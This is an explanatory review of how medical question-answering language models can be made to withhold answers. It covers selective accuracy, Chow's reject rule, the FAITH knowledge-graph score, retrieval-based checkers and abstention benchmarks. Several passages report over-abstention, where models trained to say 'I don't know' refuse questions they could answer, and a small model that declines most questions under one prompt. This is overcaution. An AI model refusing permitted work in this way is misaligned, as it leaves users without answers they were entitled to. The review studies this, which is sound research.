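# When a medical language model should decline to answer: factuality scores and uncertainty scores as triggers

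## How a medical question-answering model comes to decline a question

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and writes replies to what users type. Doctors, students and patients ask such models medical questions, and the models almost always reply. Some replies contain hallucinations, which are false statements written as fluently as the true ones. A developer can limit the harm by having the system withhold an answer when there is reason to think it is wrong. This is called abstention, or declining to answer.

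A results page from a company that tests language models, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), has an example of an answer that a system would do well to withhold. The question describes a 71-year-old Black woman who has felt tired for eight months. Her haemoglobin is 13.3 g/dL, her creatinine 0.9 mg/dL and her alkaline phosphatase 100 U/L. Which further laboratory test would help most in finding the cause: cancer antigen 27-29, ferritin, gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase or calcitriol? The model chose calcitriol. In its justification it called all three results normal, named vitamin D deficiency as a common cause of fatigue in older and darker-skinned people, explained that melanin reduces the skin's production of the vitamin, and concluded that the doctor should measure calcitriol, the vitamin's active form. The correct choice was gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, an enzyme that helps to show whether raised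 alkaline phosphatase comes from the liver. (Vals AI had inserted a stereotyped remark about the patient to test for racial bias, and the model's justification brings in another, about her diet.)

The wording of that reply doesn't show that it is wrong, and several of its statements are true on their own. Methods for catching such a reply work in three steps. First, the model generates an answer, usually with a justification. A separate procedure then computes a score for the answer. Finally, a rule compares the score with a threshold and either releases the answer or withholds it. The score used for this decision is the trigger. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) call their version Reject-to-Answer in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. Because none of these steps changes the model, a developer can change the trigger or the threshold without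 retraining.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and selective risk

An ordinary exam can be scored with one number, the share of right answers, but a system that may decline questions needs at least two. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, and selective risk is the share that are wrong, so selective accuracy and selective risk add up to 100%.

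Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. A score-based rule withholds 20 of the answers, 12 wrong and 8 right. The system now answers 80 questions, so its coverage is 80%. Of those answers, 72 are right and 8 are wrong, so selective accuracy is 90% and selective risk is 10%. If the rule had picked 20 answers at random, it would on average have removed 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and accuracy would have stayed at 80%. The ten-point gain comes entirely from the score's tendency to rank wrong answers below right ones. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the general point that when a threshold determines which answers are withheld, performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

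*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this with a predictor $f$ that produces the answer and a selector $g$ that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the probability that $g(x)=1$. Selective risk is $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g(x)=1]$, the average loss over the answered questions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the selective risk in the example is 10%.

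Selective accuracy leaves out the 8 right answers that the rule withheld. A system that answered only one question would score 100% if that answer was right. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists a measure that does reflect the lost answers. Effective reliability is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all questions, including those the system declined. In the example it rises from 60% to 64%, a much smaller improvement than the rise in accuracy suggests. It rises only because more than half of the withheld answers were wrong.

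Effective reliability weights right and wrong answers equally, which may not suit medicine. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) argues that a system which gets 90% of questions right but cannot pick out its errors is far less useful than one which answers 60% with near-certainty and abstains on the rest. The first system scores higher on effective reliability, at 80% against about 60%. The second is more useful only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems a safe assumption for a drug dose, but probably not for a student revising for an exam.

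### The reject option, from Chow to language models

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this weighing of wrong answers against declined ones to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on pattern recognition, the automatic sorting of inputs, such as printed characters, into classes. A recogniser with a reject option may decline to name the class. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1. If the best guess has probability $p$ of being right, answering carries an average penalty of $1-p$, so Chow's rule is to reject whenever $p$ is below $1-\lambda$. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a rejection, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the machine should answer only when its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how the error rate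 and the reject rate depend on each other under this rule.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to reject an input. The input may be ambiguous, meaning that it fits more than one class, or novel, meaning that it resembles little or nothing in the training data. In medicine, an ambiguous input might be a set of symptoms that suits two diseases equally well, and a novel one might involve a disease so rare that it hardly appears in the training data. Machine-learning researchers took up the reject option again in the 2010s under the name selective classification, the source of the terms coverage and selective risk.

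Chow's rule requires the true probabilities, which a language model doesn't supply. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can sometimes read off the probability that the model gives to each option letter, but Wen and colleagues cite evidence that these probabilities can be poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are not right 90% of the time. Free-text answers are harder still, because the probability of one exact wording is a poor guide to the probability of its meaning. Developers therefore use a substitute score and look for a workable threshold, often a percentile, so that the system withholds, say, the worst-scoring 10% of answers.

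A score with a threshold is one way to get a language model to decline. Wen and colleagues also describe training a model on examples in which "I don't know" replaces its wrong answers. This helps, but several groups found that it also made models refuse questions they could have answered, a problem called over-abstention. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, instead added an explicit option to abstain to multiple-choice medical questions. Adding this option did much more to produce safer abstention than removing essential details from the question did, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. With both of these methods the model itself declines, whereas under a threshold rule the model has already answered and the surrounding system decides whether to decline.

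### Declining out of doubt and declining by policy

A chatbot may refuse a question because its developer trained it to avoid the subject, whether or not the answer is in doubt. *RefusalBench* (2025) separates epistemic refusal, where the information behind an answer is unreliable, from compliance refusal, where the answer would break a safety policy. In *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) give a medical example of compliance refusal: requests for prescription drugs without authorisation. The system should refuse such a request even when the model could answer it accurately and confidently, so factuality and uncertainty scores are relevant only to epistemic refusal.

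Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety look much the same from the outside, and there is some evidence that they overlap inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. A request for a phone number, for instance, might concern a person who does not exist in one version and a real, sensitive target in another, and each version had a harmless twin that the model should answer. They compared the internal activations of six models, all small by current standards. The shift from answering to refusing pointed in similar directions for the two kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 would mean the same direction. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also sorted the knowledge cases with 80% to 86%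 accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals sorted the safety cases with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing.

None of those prompts tested clinical knowledge, so the result applies only loosely to medicine. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every refusal by a medical chatbot means it can't answer correctly. A model that declines a question about opioid doses may be able to give the right answer. A threshold rule avoids this confusion because anyone who inspects the system can see which score led to the refusal.

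### The question sets

Four sets of questions recur in this research, three of them multiple choice and one open-ended.

- MedQA comes from medical licensing exams and mock tests. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in English, each with four options. Many describe a patient at length and ask for the likeliest diagnosis or the best next step.
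- MedMCQA is also multiple choice and much larger. *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. They tend to turn on a single fact.
- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Medical researchers use the questions from subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.
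- LiveQA is the open-ended set. Its medical questions, as *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) describes them, are a random selection from those that members of the public send to the US National Library of Medicine, on matters such as side effects or how to taper a drug. Graders compare each reply with reference answers.

Question format matters a good deal when measuring abstention. A program can mark every answer on a multiple-choice set and calculate selective accuracy directly. But a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a model can pick the right letter for a bad reason. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models the same questions with and without the options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. Patients don't supply four options, so an error rate from MedQA is probably a poor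 guide to how many wrong answers a trigger would need to catch in practice. Open-ended questions are closer to practice but harder to mark. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, point out that human graders are expensive and that measures of word overlap fail when answers express the same meaning in different words. They use other language models as judges, so the judges' mistakes affect the measured accuracy.

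The other problem is that these benchmarks are old, and recent models get most of the questions right. In 2020, Jin and colleagues' best system answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test reached 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions, so a model scoring 94.7% gets fewer than 70 wrong, too few to distinguish two triggers of similar quality with much confidence. Vals AI no longer runs new models on MedQA. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model on which Zhou and colleagues compared their triggers, scored 88.16% in Vals AI's runs. It got about one question in eight wrong, which gives more errors to test triggers on.

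MedQA and MedMCQA were also not designed to test declining. Machcha and colleagues object that they reward accuracy and ignore whether a model should have withheld its answer. Every question has an answer key, so a model can only be said to have needed to decline if its answer would have been wrong. But when a real patient leaves out half their medical history, there may be no answer that is safe to give.

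### What the trigger measures

The developer still has to choose a score. A factuality trigger depends on whether the answer agrees with an outside source of medical knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' score, FAITH, breaks the answer into single claims and looks for links in a medical database between the concepts in each claim. An uncertainty trigger depends on how uncertain the model is about its answer. A developer can, for example, ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the replies differ in meaning.

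Wen and colleagues write that a system should abstain if the model is not confident enough or if its output is likely to be wrong, and they group both conditions under the limits of the model's knowledge. A model that is confident but wrong meets only the second condition. Wang and colleagues write that hallucinations almost always coincide with misplaced confidence, and an uncertainty trigger would miss those hallucinations. But Zhou and colleagues found that withholding GPT-4o's most uncertain answers raised its accuracy on MedQA, so the model must be uncertain about at least some of its errors.

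A factuality trigger, by contrast, depends on what the outside source contains. Jin and colleagues asked two physicians to check 100 of the English MedQA questions against a collection of 18 medical textbooks. The books held enough evidence to answer 88 of them. For the other 12, a checker using the same books would have had too little evidence, however good its method of comparison.

The two triggers would work differently on the calcitriol answer. If the model gave ferritin on a second attempt and gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase on a third, the disagreement would raise its uncertainty score, and the system might withhold the answer without consulting any medical source. If the model chose calcitriol every time, only an outside check could flag the answer. That check would find support for the link between vitamin D deficiency and fatigue, and for calcitriol as the active form of the vitamin.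 It would catch the mistake only if it tested the claim that an alkaline phosphatase of 100 U/L is normal in this patient, or the step from her symptoms to the calcitriol test.

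## Scoring the factuality of an answer against medical knowledge

A justification like the one for calcitriol mixes true statements with false ones, so a checker usually splits it into single claims first. Zhou and colleagues compute FAITH ("fact-aware evaluation of LLM-generated contents in healthcare") in four steps. GPT-4o extracts the claims. A matching step looks up the medical concepts of each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by named relations. A search then finds the shortest path between the two concepts, and a formula turns that path into a number. The score of the whole answer is the mean over its claims. FAITH needs no reference answer and no training on marked examples, so a developer can run it on questions that nobody has answered yet. (Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use the same acronym for an unrelated training method that draws on a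 model's own uncertainty.)

### From sentences to claims

Each claim is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. The calcitriol answer would yield triples such as (vitamin D deficiency, causes, fatigue) and (melanin, reduces, vitamin D production). The prompt tells GPT-4o to list the medical entities in the answer and then identify the relations between them, and it includes five examples written by clinicians. Further rounds of prompting pick up claims the model missed. Another instruction tells the model to reread its list critically and remove claims that are not in the answer.

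Zhou and colleagues tested the extraction step on its own using BioRED and DDI13, two collections of biomedical text with the relations already marked. The extra rounds mainly helped the extractor find more of the marked relations, while the skeptical re-reading mainly kept out false ones. GPT-4o was only slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the open models Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse, so this step doesn't seem to need a top model.

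Some statements don't fit into a triple. "An alkaline phosphatase of 100 U/L is normal in this patient" concerns a number, a reference range and a particular woman, and it has no obvious second concept for the graph to connect. An extractor would probably drop the statement or make it vaguer, even though it was one of the two places where an outside check could have caught the calcitriol mistake.

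### Matching concepts and finding a path

Doctors and language models use many names for the same medical concept. FAITH handles this with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. UMLS combines more than 200 medical vocabularies, including MeSH, the index terms for biomedical papers, and SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records. It gives each concept an identifier that all its synonyms share, so "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) have the same identifier. Zhou and colleagues also used UMLS as their knowledge graph. Their version, 2025AA, has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships.

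If FAITH can't match the entities in a claim, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. For the remaining claims, it searches the graph for only the shortest path from subject to object, because checking every path in a graph of this size would take too long.

### The two formulas

Path length alone would be a poor measure of whether a claim is true. A drug can be one step away from a disease in the graph because it treats the disease or because it worsens it. The graph labels these relations "indication" and "contraindication", so FAITH compares the relations along the path with the relation in the claim.

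Write the path as $p=(e_1,r_1,e_2,\ldots,r_{k-1},e_k)$, with $k$ concepts $e_i$ and $k-1$ relations $r_i$ between them. The claim is $t$, and its relation is $\hat{r}$. The relation similarity is

$$S(p,t)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\cos(r_i,\hat{r}).$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to phrases so that phrases with related meanings get similar lists. Its lowest value is −1, when the two embeddings point in opposite directions. $S$ is the average over all the relations on the path.

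The score of the claim is this similarity divided by a cost, $W(p,t)=S(p,t)/C(p,t)$. The cost has one term for each relation on the path:

$$C(p,t)=\frac{1}{u(r_{k-1},\hat{r})}+\sum_{j=1}^{k-2}\frac{e^{\alpha PR(e_{j+1})}}{u(r_j,\hat{r})}.$$

Longer paths have more terms and so lower scores.

The quantity $u(r_i,\hat{r})$ measures how closely two types of relation are associated in the graph. Zhou and colleagues compute it from a contracted line graph, where each node is a type of relation and two nodes are joined when their relations meet at the same concept. "Treats" would often meet "prevents" at the same drug, but would rarely meet "is located in" there. A step along a relation that rarely occurs near the claim's own relation has a small $u$ and therefore a high cost.

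$PR(e_i)$ is the PageRank of a concept in the middle of the path. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is high for a node that many other well-connected nodes link to. A very general concept such as "disease" is linked to a huge number of others, so a path through it is weak evidence that its two ends are related. Giovanni Ciampaglia and colleagues made this argument in 2015 for fact-checking with general knowledge graphs. FAITH applies it by multiplying the penalty for a step into each middle concept by $e^{\alpha PR(e_i)}$, with $\alpha$ set to 100. The last step has no such factor, because it ends at the claim's own object.

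### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that a drug treats a disease, and the graph links them directly. The similarity is 0.8 and the co-occurrence is 0.9. The path has no middle concept, so the sum is empty and the cost is 1/0.9. The score is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Now suppose the shortest path has two steps and goes through a generic concept with a PageRank of 0.01. The average similarity is 0.6 and both co-occurrences are 0.5. The first step has a length of $e^{1}/0.5$, about 5.44, and the second has a length of 1/0.5, or 2. The score is 0.6 divided by the total length of 7.44, about 0.08. The table adds two variants with the same similarity and co-occurrences but with specific middle concepts, whose PageRank is close to zero. All the numbers are invented.

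| Path | Similarity | Cost | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Two steps, specific middle concept | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Three steps, specific middle concepts | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Two steps, generic middle concept | 0.6 | 7.44 | 0.08 |

A direct link scores far higher than any indirect path. The three-step path through specific concepts also scores higher than the two-step path through a generic one, but if both paths existed, FAITH would never evaluate the longer one because it stops at the shortest. Generic concepts create many short paths, so the search tends to go through the nodes that the formula penalises.

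The penalty may affect only a handful of very large hubs, unless the implementation rescales the PageRank values. These values normally add up to 1 over the whole graph, so in a graph of 3.4 million concepts the average is about 0.0000003. At that value, $e^{100PR}$ is practically 1. It reaches about 2.7 at a PageRank of 0.01, which is about 34,000 times the average.

Zhou and colleagues give the final score's range as −1 to 1 and interpret positive values as agreement with medical knowledge and negative values as contradiction. There is no natural pass mark, since a correct claim that the graph supports only indirectly might score 0.08. A trigger can work without one because only the ranking of the answers matters.

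### How far the score agrees with clinicians

Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, all with a medical degree and at least five years of practice, to rate answers to 16 questions from MS-AKT, a multiple-choice set. Each question had an official answer, a response from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1. Each clinician rated five responses from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, potential harm and overall quality, and at least two clinicians rated each response. The clinicians agreed reasonably well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64).

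FAITH scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' judgments, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. All the other automatic measures compared had considerably lower correlations. BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences a response shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081.

The sample is small, though. Twenty clinicians rated five responses each, giving 100 ratings, but 16 questions with three responses each give at most 48 responses. With 48 data points, a correlation of 0.696 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.82. Mixing sources probably also raises the correlation. Clinicians rated the official answers highest, then GPT-4o's, then Llama 3.1's, so a score that only distinguished the three sources would still correlate with the ratings. A trigger must meet a harder requirement, which is to separate good answers from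 bad ones by the same model.

The same problem affects another of their results. FAITH gave five models significantly different average scores on all four of their question sets, while several other measures gave them similar scores. This result makes FAITH useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of how well the score ranks a single model's answers, which their Reject-to-Answer experiment tests.

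The results on other kinds of text are more reassuring. On 345 summaries of clinical trials, FAITH had a correlation of 0.61 with existing expert assessments, again the highest of the measures compared. It also gave clearly different scores to true and false claims in two existing collections, HealthFC (750 health claims) and BEAR-FACT (300).

A factuality score should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase every response ten times, and the standard deviation of the FAITH scores averaged 1.4% of their mean, compared with 91% for BLEU-4. But they instructed GPT-4o to keep the medical terms and relationships and to change things like sentence structure and pronouns. FAITH discards sentence structure at the extraction step, so its scores were unlikely to change much. Swapping "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" would have tested the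 matching step too.

### Finding the worst claim

FAITH scores each claim separately, so it can also show which part of an answer caused a low score. To check this, the clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in every justification they had rated below 5 for factuality. Of FAITH's lowest-scoring claims, 65% matched the clinicians' choice (precision 0.65), and FAITH found 59% of the claims the clinicians had marked (recall 0.59).

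So FAITH misses the worst error about four times in ten when only its lowest-scoring claim is counted. In 83.6% of the justifications, the clinicians' choice was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims, but that is a loose test if a justification contains only eight or ten claims. Some of the disagreement may come from the clinicians, since two doctors can differ over which error is worst. A short list that usually includes the right claim would still save some reading for a reviewer checking a withheld answer.

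Zhou and colleagues also examined which relations were most common in GPT-4o's lowest-scoring claims. Nearly half involved the signs and features of diseases, which they take as evidence that models struggle to get from symptoms to a diagnosis. They may be right, but the same result would appear if UMLS recorded symptoms less completely than, say, drug ingredients, because FAITH gives a low score to a true claim that is missing from the graph.

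### What a low score can mean

The most serious weakness of FAITH is that it gives a true claim a low score when the graph contains both concepts but not the fact that connects them. It finds a roundabout path instead, as it does for a false claim about two barely related concepts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the graph can produce errors, and they deliberately damaged UMLS to test the effect. In separate tests they deleted 20% of the links at random, deleted 20% of the concepts, and added 20% false links. Deleting concepts and adding false links both made FAITH perform worse. False links are particularly harmful to a shortest-path search because they may create shortcuts between unrelated concepts. Replacing UMLS with another graph, either PrimeKG or OGBL-biokg, changed performance but not the ranking of the models.

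In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of knowledge graph affects a factuality check. They checked claims in the same answers from three small medical models against retrieved passages, with and without a graph. The checker labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted when it used the passages alone. This rose to 34.2% with DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for existing drugs, and fell to 25.2% with BioPortal, a hub of medical vocabularies.

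Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point difference to coverage, since DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of concepts in the claims and BioPortal covered 94.2%. Good coverage probably helps, but much of the gain seems to come from using the graph sparingly. They used BioPortal with an extra rule, selective gating, which ignores the graph unless it strongly conflicts with a confident verdict from the text. Without this rule, adding BioPortal slightly increased the share of contradicted claims for all three models in the main version of the checker. They also matched and scored claims differently for the two graphs.

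FAITH treats two kinds of gap in its knowledge graph differently. It excludes a claim if one of the concepts is missing from the graph, so the claim doesn't affect the score. If both concepts are in the graph but no connection between them is recorded, FAITH keeps the claim and the score falls. Zhou and colleagues describe the exclusion as a conservative choice because it limits FAITH to claims that the graph covers. I question whether it is conservative for a system that has to decide whether to release an answer. Suppose an answer has ten claims, and the nine about a new drug match nothing in the graph. If the tenth, that diabetes raises blood sugar, scores 0.9, the whole answer scores 0.9. A developer could guard against this by also recording how many claims FAITH was able to check and withholding answers when that number is too low.

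The comparison of relations can also fail to catch a claim that reverses the correct relation. The cost in the formula is always positive, so a claim can score below zero only if its relation similarity is negative. Embeddings tend to place opposites close together, because words like "indicated" and "contraindicated" appear in much the same sentences. Suppose their similarity were 0.7, and an answer recommended a drug for a disease when the graph directly links the two as contraindicated. With a co-occurrence of 0.9, the claim would score 0.63, not far below the 0.72 of the correct claim in the worked example. The co-occurrence term would do little to lower the score, since the same drugs have both indications and contraindications. The results on HealthFC and BEAR-FACT show that FAITH separates true claims from false ones in general, but many false health claims link unrelated things, which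 is an easier case than a reversed relation.

Averaging claim scores can also hide an error. Two claims at 0.72 and one at 0.08 average 0.51, while nine claims at 0.72 and one at 0.08 average 0.66. The longer answer contains the same mistake but is more likely to pass a threshold.

### Checking claims against text

Most factuality checkers compare claims with written sources. The best-known early example is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into atomic claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to biomedicine, using GPT-4o to split answers into claims and a model with access to online documents to judge each claim true or false. On its 8,573 questions, drawn from research papers, an average of 94% of the claims in GPT-4o's own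 answers were judged true.

The Retrieval-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (RAFE) is better suited to use as a trigger. *LEAF* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds it from an open model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and a library of medical textbooks, PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls and Wikipedia. The model splits an answer into statements, writes search queries for each, runs three searches per statement and labels the statement as supported or not. The score is the share of supported statements, but RAFE passes an answer as factually correct only if every statement is supported, so one unsupported statement fails an answer even when its score is high.

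In one example, a man with bladder cancer has side effects from cisplatin, and the question asks how the drug attacks the tumour. The model answered that it stabilises microtubules, part of the cell's internal skeleton, but the correct answer was that it cross-links DNA. RAFE scored the response 0.2 because it found support for one of the five statements. It checked the final choice of answer together with the question and rejected it. FAITH checks only relations between medical concepts, so it may have no claim that corresponds to the final choice, and true claims can support a wrong conclusion.

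Tran and colleagues compared RAFE's verdicts with the answer keys of five medical question sets. On MedQA, 86.5% of the Llama 3 70B answers that RAFE passed were right, and RAFE passed 75.4% of all the right answers. A system that released only the answers RAFE passed would therefore have a selective accuracy of 86.5%, 13 points above the model's 73.5% accuracy without retrieval. If the 73.5% describes the same answers that RAFE checked, the system would cover about 64% of the questions, and half of the answers it withheld would have been right. Its effective reliability would stay at about 47%. On MedMCQA, RAFE passed only 43.9% of the right answers. Requiring support for every statement evidently makes RAFE reject many right answers.

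Text sources cover things that don't fit into a graph, but the model that interprets them can misread them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MEDFACT*, collected 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to Chinese patients' questions, along with evidence from the web. Annotators with medical backgrounds reviewed a label for each claim. GPT-4o mini did best of the models tested, matching the label for 71.0% of the claims in the test set. Calling every claim "supported" would have matched 64.0%. People scored 88.9% on a sample of 2,000 claims. Newer models may well do better than those tested.

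The models had particular trouble when the evidence was on the right subject but didn't settle the claim. One claim gave the normal range of the liver enzyme AST as 8 to 40 U/L. The evidence described the enzyme without giving a range, and models labeled the claim partly supported when the right label was "uncertain". The calcitriol answer depended on this kind of statement, so switching from a graph to text doesn't automatically solve the problem. Evidence clearly refuted fewer than 1% of the claims in the collection, while about 10% were uncertain. A checker will therefore find missing evidence far more often than contradiction, and a developer has to decide whether a claim without evidence should count against an answer.

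Some methods check claims against both retrieved text and a knowledge graph. Ji and colleagues give the example of the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that aspirin can bring on in these children, and the text check put the probability that they supported the claim at 0.93. The graph gave the claim a support score of only 0.05. The gating rule combines the two scores when the text check is confident and the graph strongly disagrees, and here the result was 0.18. The rule applied to 12.3% of the claims that had a match in the graph. When the graph changed a verdict, the change was right in 72% of cases about drug side effects and 68% of cases about treatments, but it made the verdict worse in 23% of cases about lifestyle. *GraphCheck*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, instead extracts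 a graph from the text itself, because checkers that work from long documents often miss errors that depend on several connected facts.

### How splitting changes the score

All of these scores depend on how the checker divides the answer into claims. If it finds three claims and one is false, two thirds are true. If it splits one of the true claims into three, 80% are true, although the answer is the same. With a threshold of 70%, the system would withhold the answer in the first case and release it in the second. Claim counts vary about this much in practice. The three extraction models that Ji and colleagues trained produced an average of 3.3, 4.7 and 5.3 claims per answer.

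Seo and colleagues compared the number of claims their splitter produced with the number a human annotator produced for 99 answers, and found no significant difference. This comparison doesn't show whether the claims themselves matched. They also removed repeated sentences before splitting, so that a model couldn't raise its score by repeating a true statement. Chen and colleagues kept only claims that seemed worth checking. From an answer about gastritis, they kept the claim that certain drugs reduce stomach acid and dropped the claim that a hot water bottle can ease stomach pain. Without such a filter, an answer full of safe generalities will tend to score well whatever it says about the treatment.

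Medical advice also often includes conditions. A splitter may reduce "Ibuprofen is fine for the pain unless you have kidney disease" to "Ibuprofen is fine for the pain", which is unsafe advice for some patients. A FAITH triple has no slot for the condition. RAFE's splitter rewrites each statement to make sense alone, adding the necessary context from the surrounding sentences. This should preserve more of these conditions but also produce longer and more complicated claims.

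A threshold is therefore valid only for the splitter and source the developer used to set it. A new extraction prompt, a new extraction model, or a new edition of UMLS, which comes out twice a year, can change every score. After any of these changes, the developer needs to score a fresh set of answers and set the threshold again.

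## Scoring the model's own uncertainty

An uncertainty score doesn't rely on a textbook or knowledge graph, so gaps in those sources can't distort it. It works only if the model behaves differently when it is about to be wrong. Some methods can detect that difference from the text of a single reply, while others need the model's internal probabilities or dozens of replies to the same question.

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer is rated more certain than a random wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure calibration. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

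### Letting the model decline

The signal that takes the least compute is the model's own choice to abstain. The developer offers an option such as "I abstain", and the system withholds an answer whenever the model selects it. Models seldom select it when tested on medical questions.

Machcha and colleagues built their benchmark, MedAbstain, from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, the original with an abstention option added at a random position, and two versions from which GPT-4.1-mini removed the single most informative clue, one with an abstention option and one without.

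Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, never abstained in any version, but some open models abstained often. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined 60% of the complete MedQA questions and 71% of those with a missing clue. Its right answers fell by about half, from 53% of the complete questions to 27%, and 68% of the answers it still gave were right. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut its abstention rate from 60% to 17%. Because the rate changes so much with the prompt, it is hard to use as a safety setting.

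The prompt may also explain some of the zeros. It included a statement that only one option was correct and the instruction "Please make your best effort and select the correct answer." A model that follows this instruction will guess rather than abstain. The software also seems to have misread some of GPT-4.1-nano's answers, since the model scored 54% on MedQA with a plain prompt but only 25% with step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4.1 scored a believable 82% with the plain prompt and still never abstained.

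In a small check of the Qwen models, human annotators judged that a clinician would decline 38 of 49 questions with a missing clue. The models declined 5 of those 38 and 2 of the other 11. Longer reasoning didn't make models abstain more often either. When Machcha and colleagues turned on Qwen3-14B's "thinking" mode, its abstention rate on complete MedQA questions fell from 22% to 12%. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, so some of the drop in abstention was justified.

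A second benchmark with a similar name, MedQAbstain, removes the correct option. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with "I abstain" and framed the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden and they were given only the options. Medical knowledge could not justify picking an answer without the question, so these models evidently pick one because they are given a list of options.

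The wording of the option also affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases, with the right answer removed. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time. When the option was reworded, it chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" in 30% of cases, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

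In another test, the models could also choose "None of the above" or "I don't know". On average, they chose "I don't know" in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, and a wrong medical option in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Guo and colleagues also report that offering "I don't know" made some models choose wrong options more often. For GPT-5.2, the rate changed by a few percentage points, up on some question sets and down on others. They tested this on only 400 questions per set, so I would not rely much on the direction of the change.

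These tests are an imperfect measure of doubt. When the right option is removed, "None of the above" becomes the correct answer, and a model can miss it because it is bad at ruling out wrong options. A chatbot talking to a patient has no list of options and may decline more readily. Still, the results show that a developer can't count on the model to decline when it should.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how sure it has to be by putting the scoring rule in the prompt: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$, which is Chow's rule with $\lambda=1-t$. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on trivia questions with 12 versions of four small open models. At $t=0.75$, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised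 the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have made the models more cautious.

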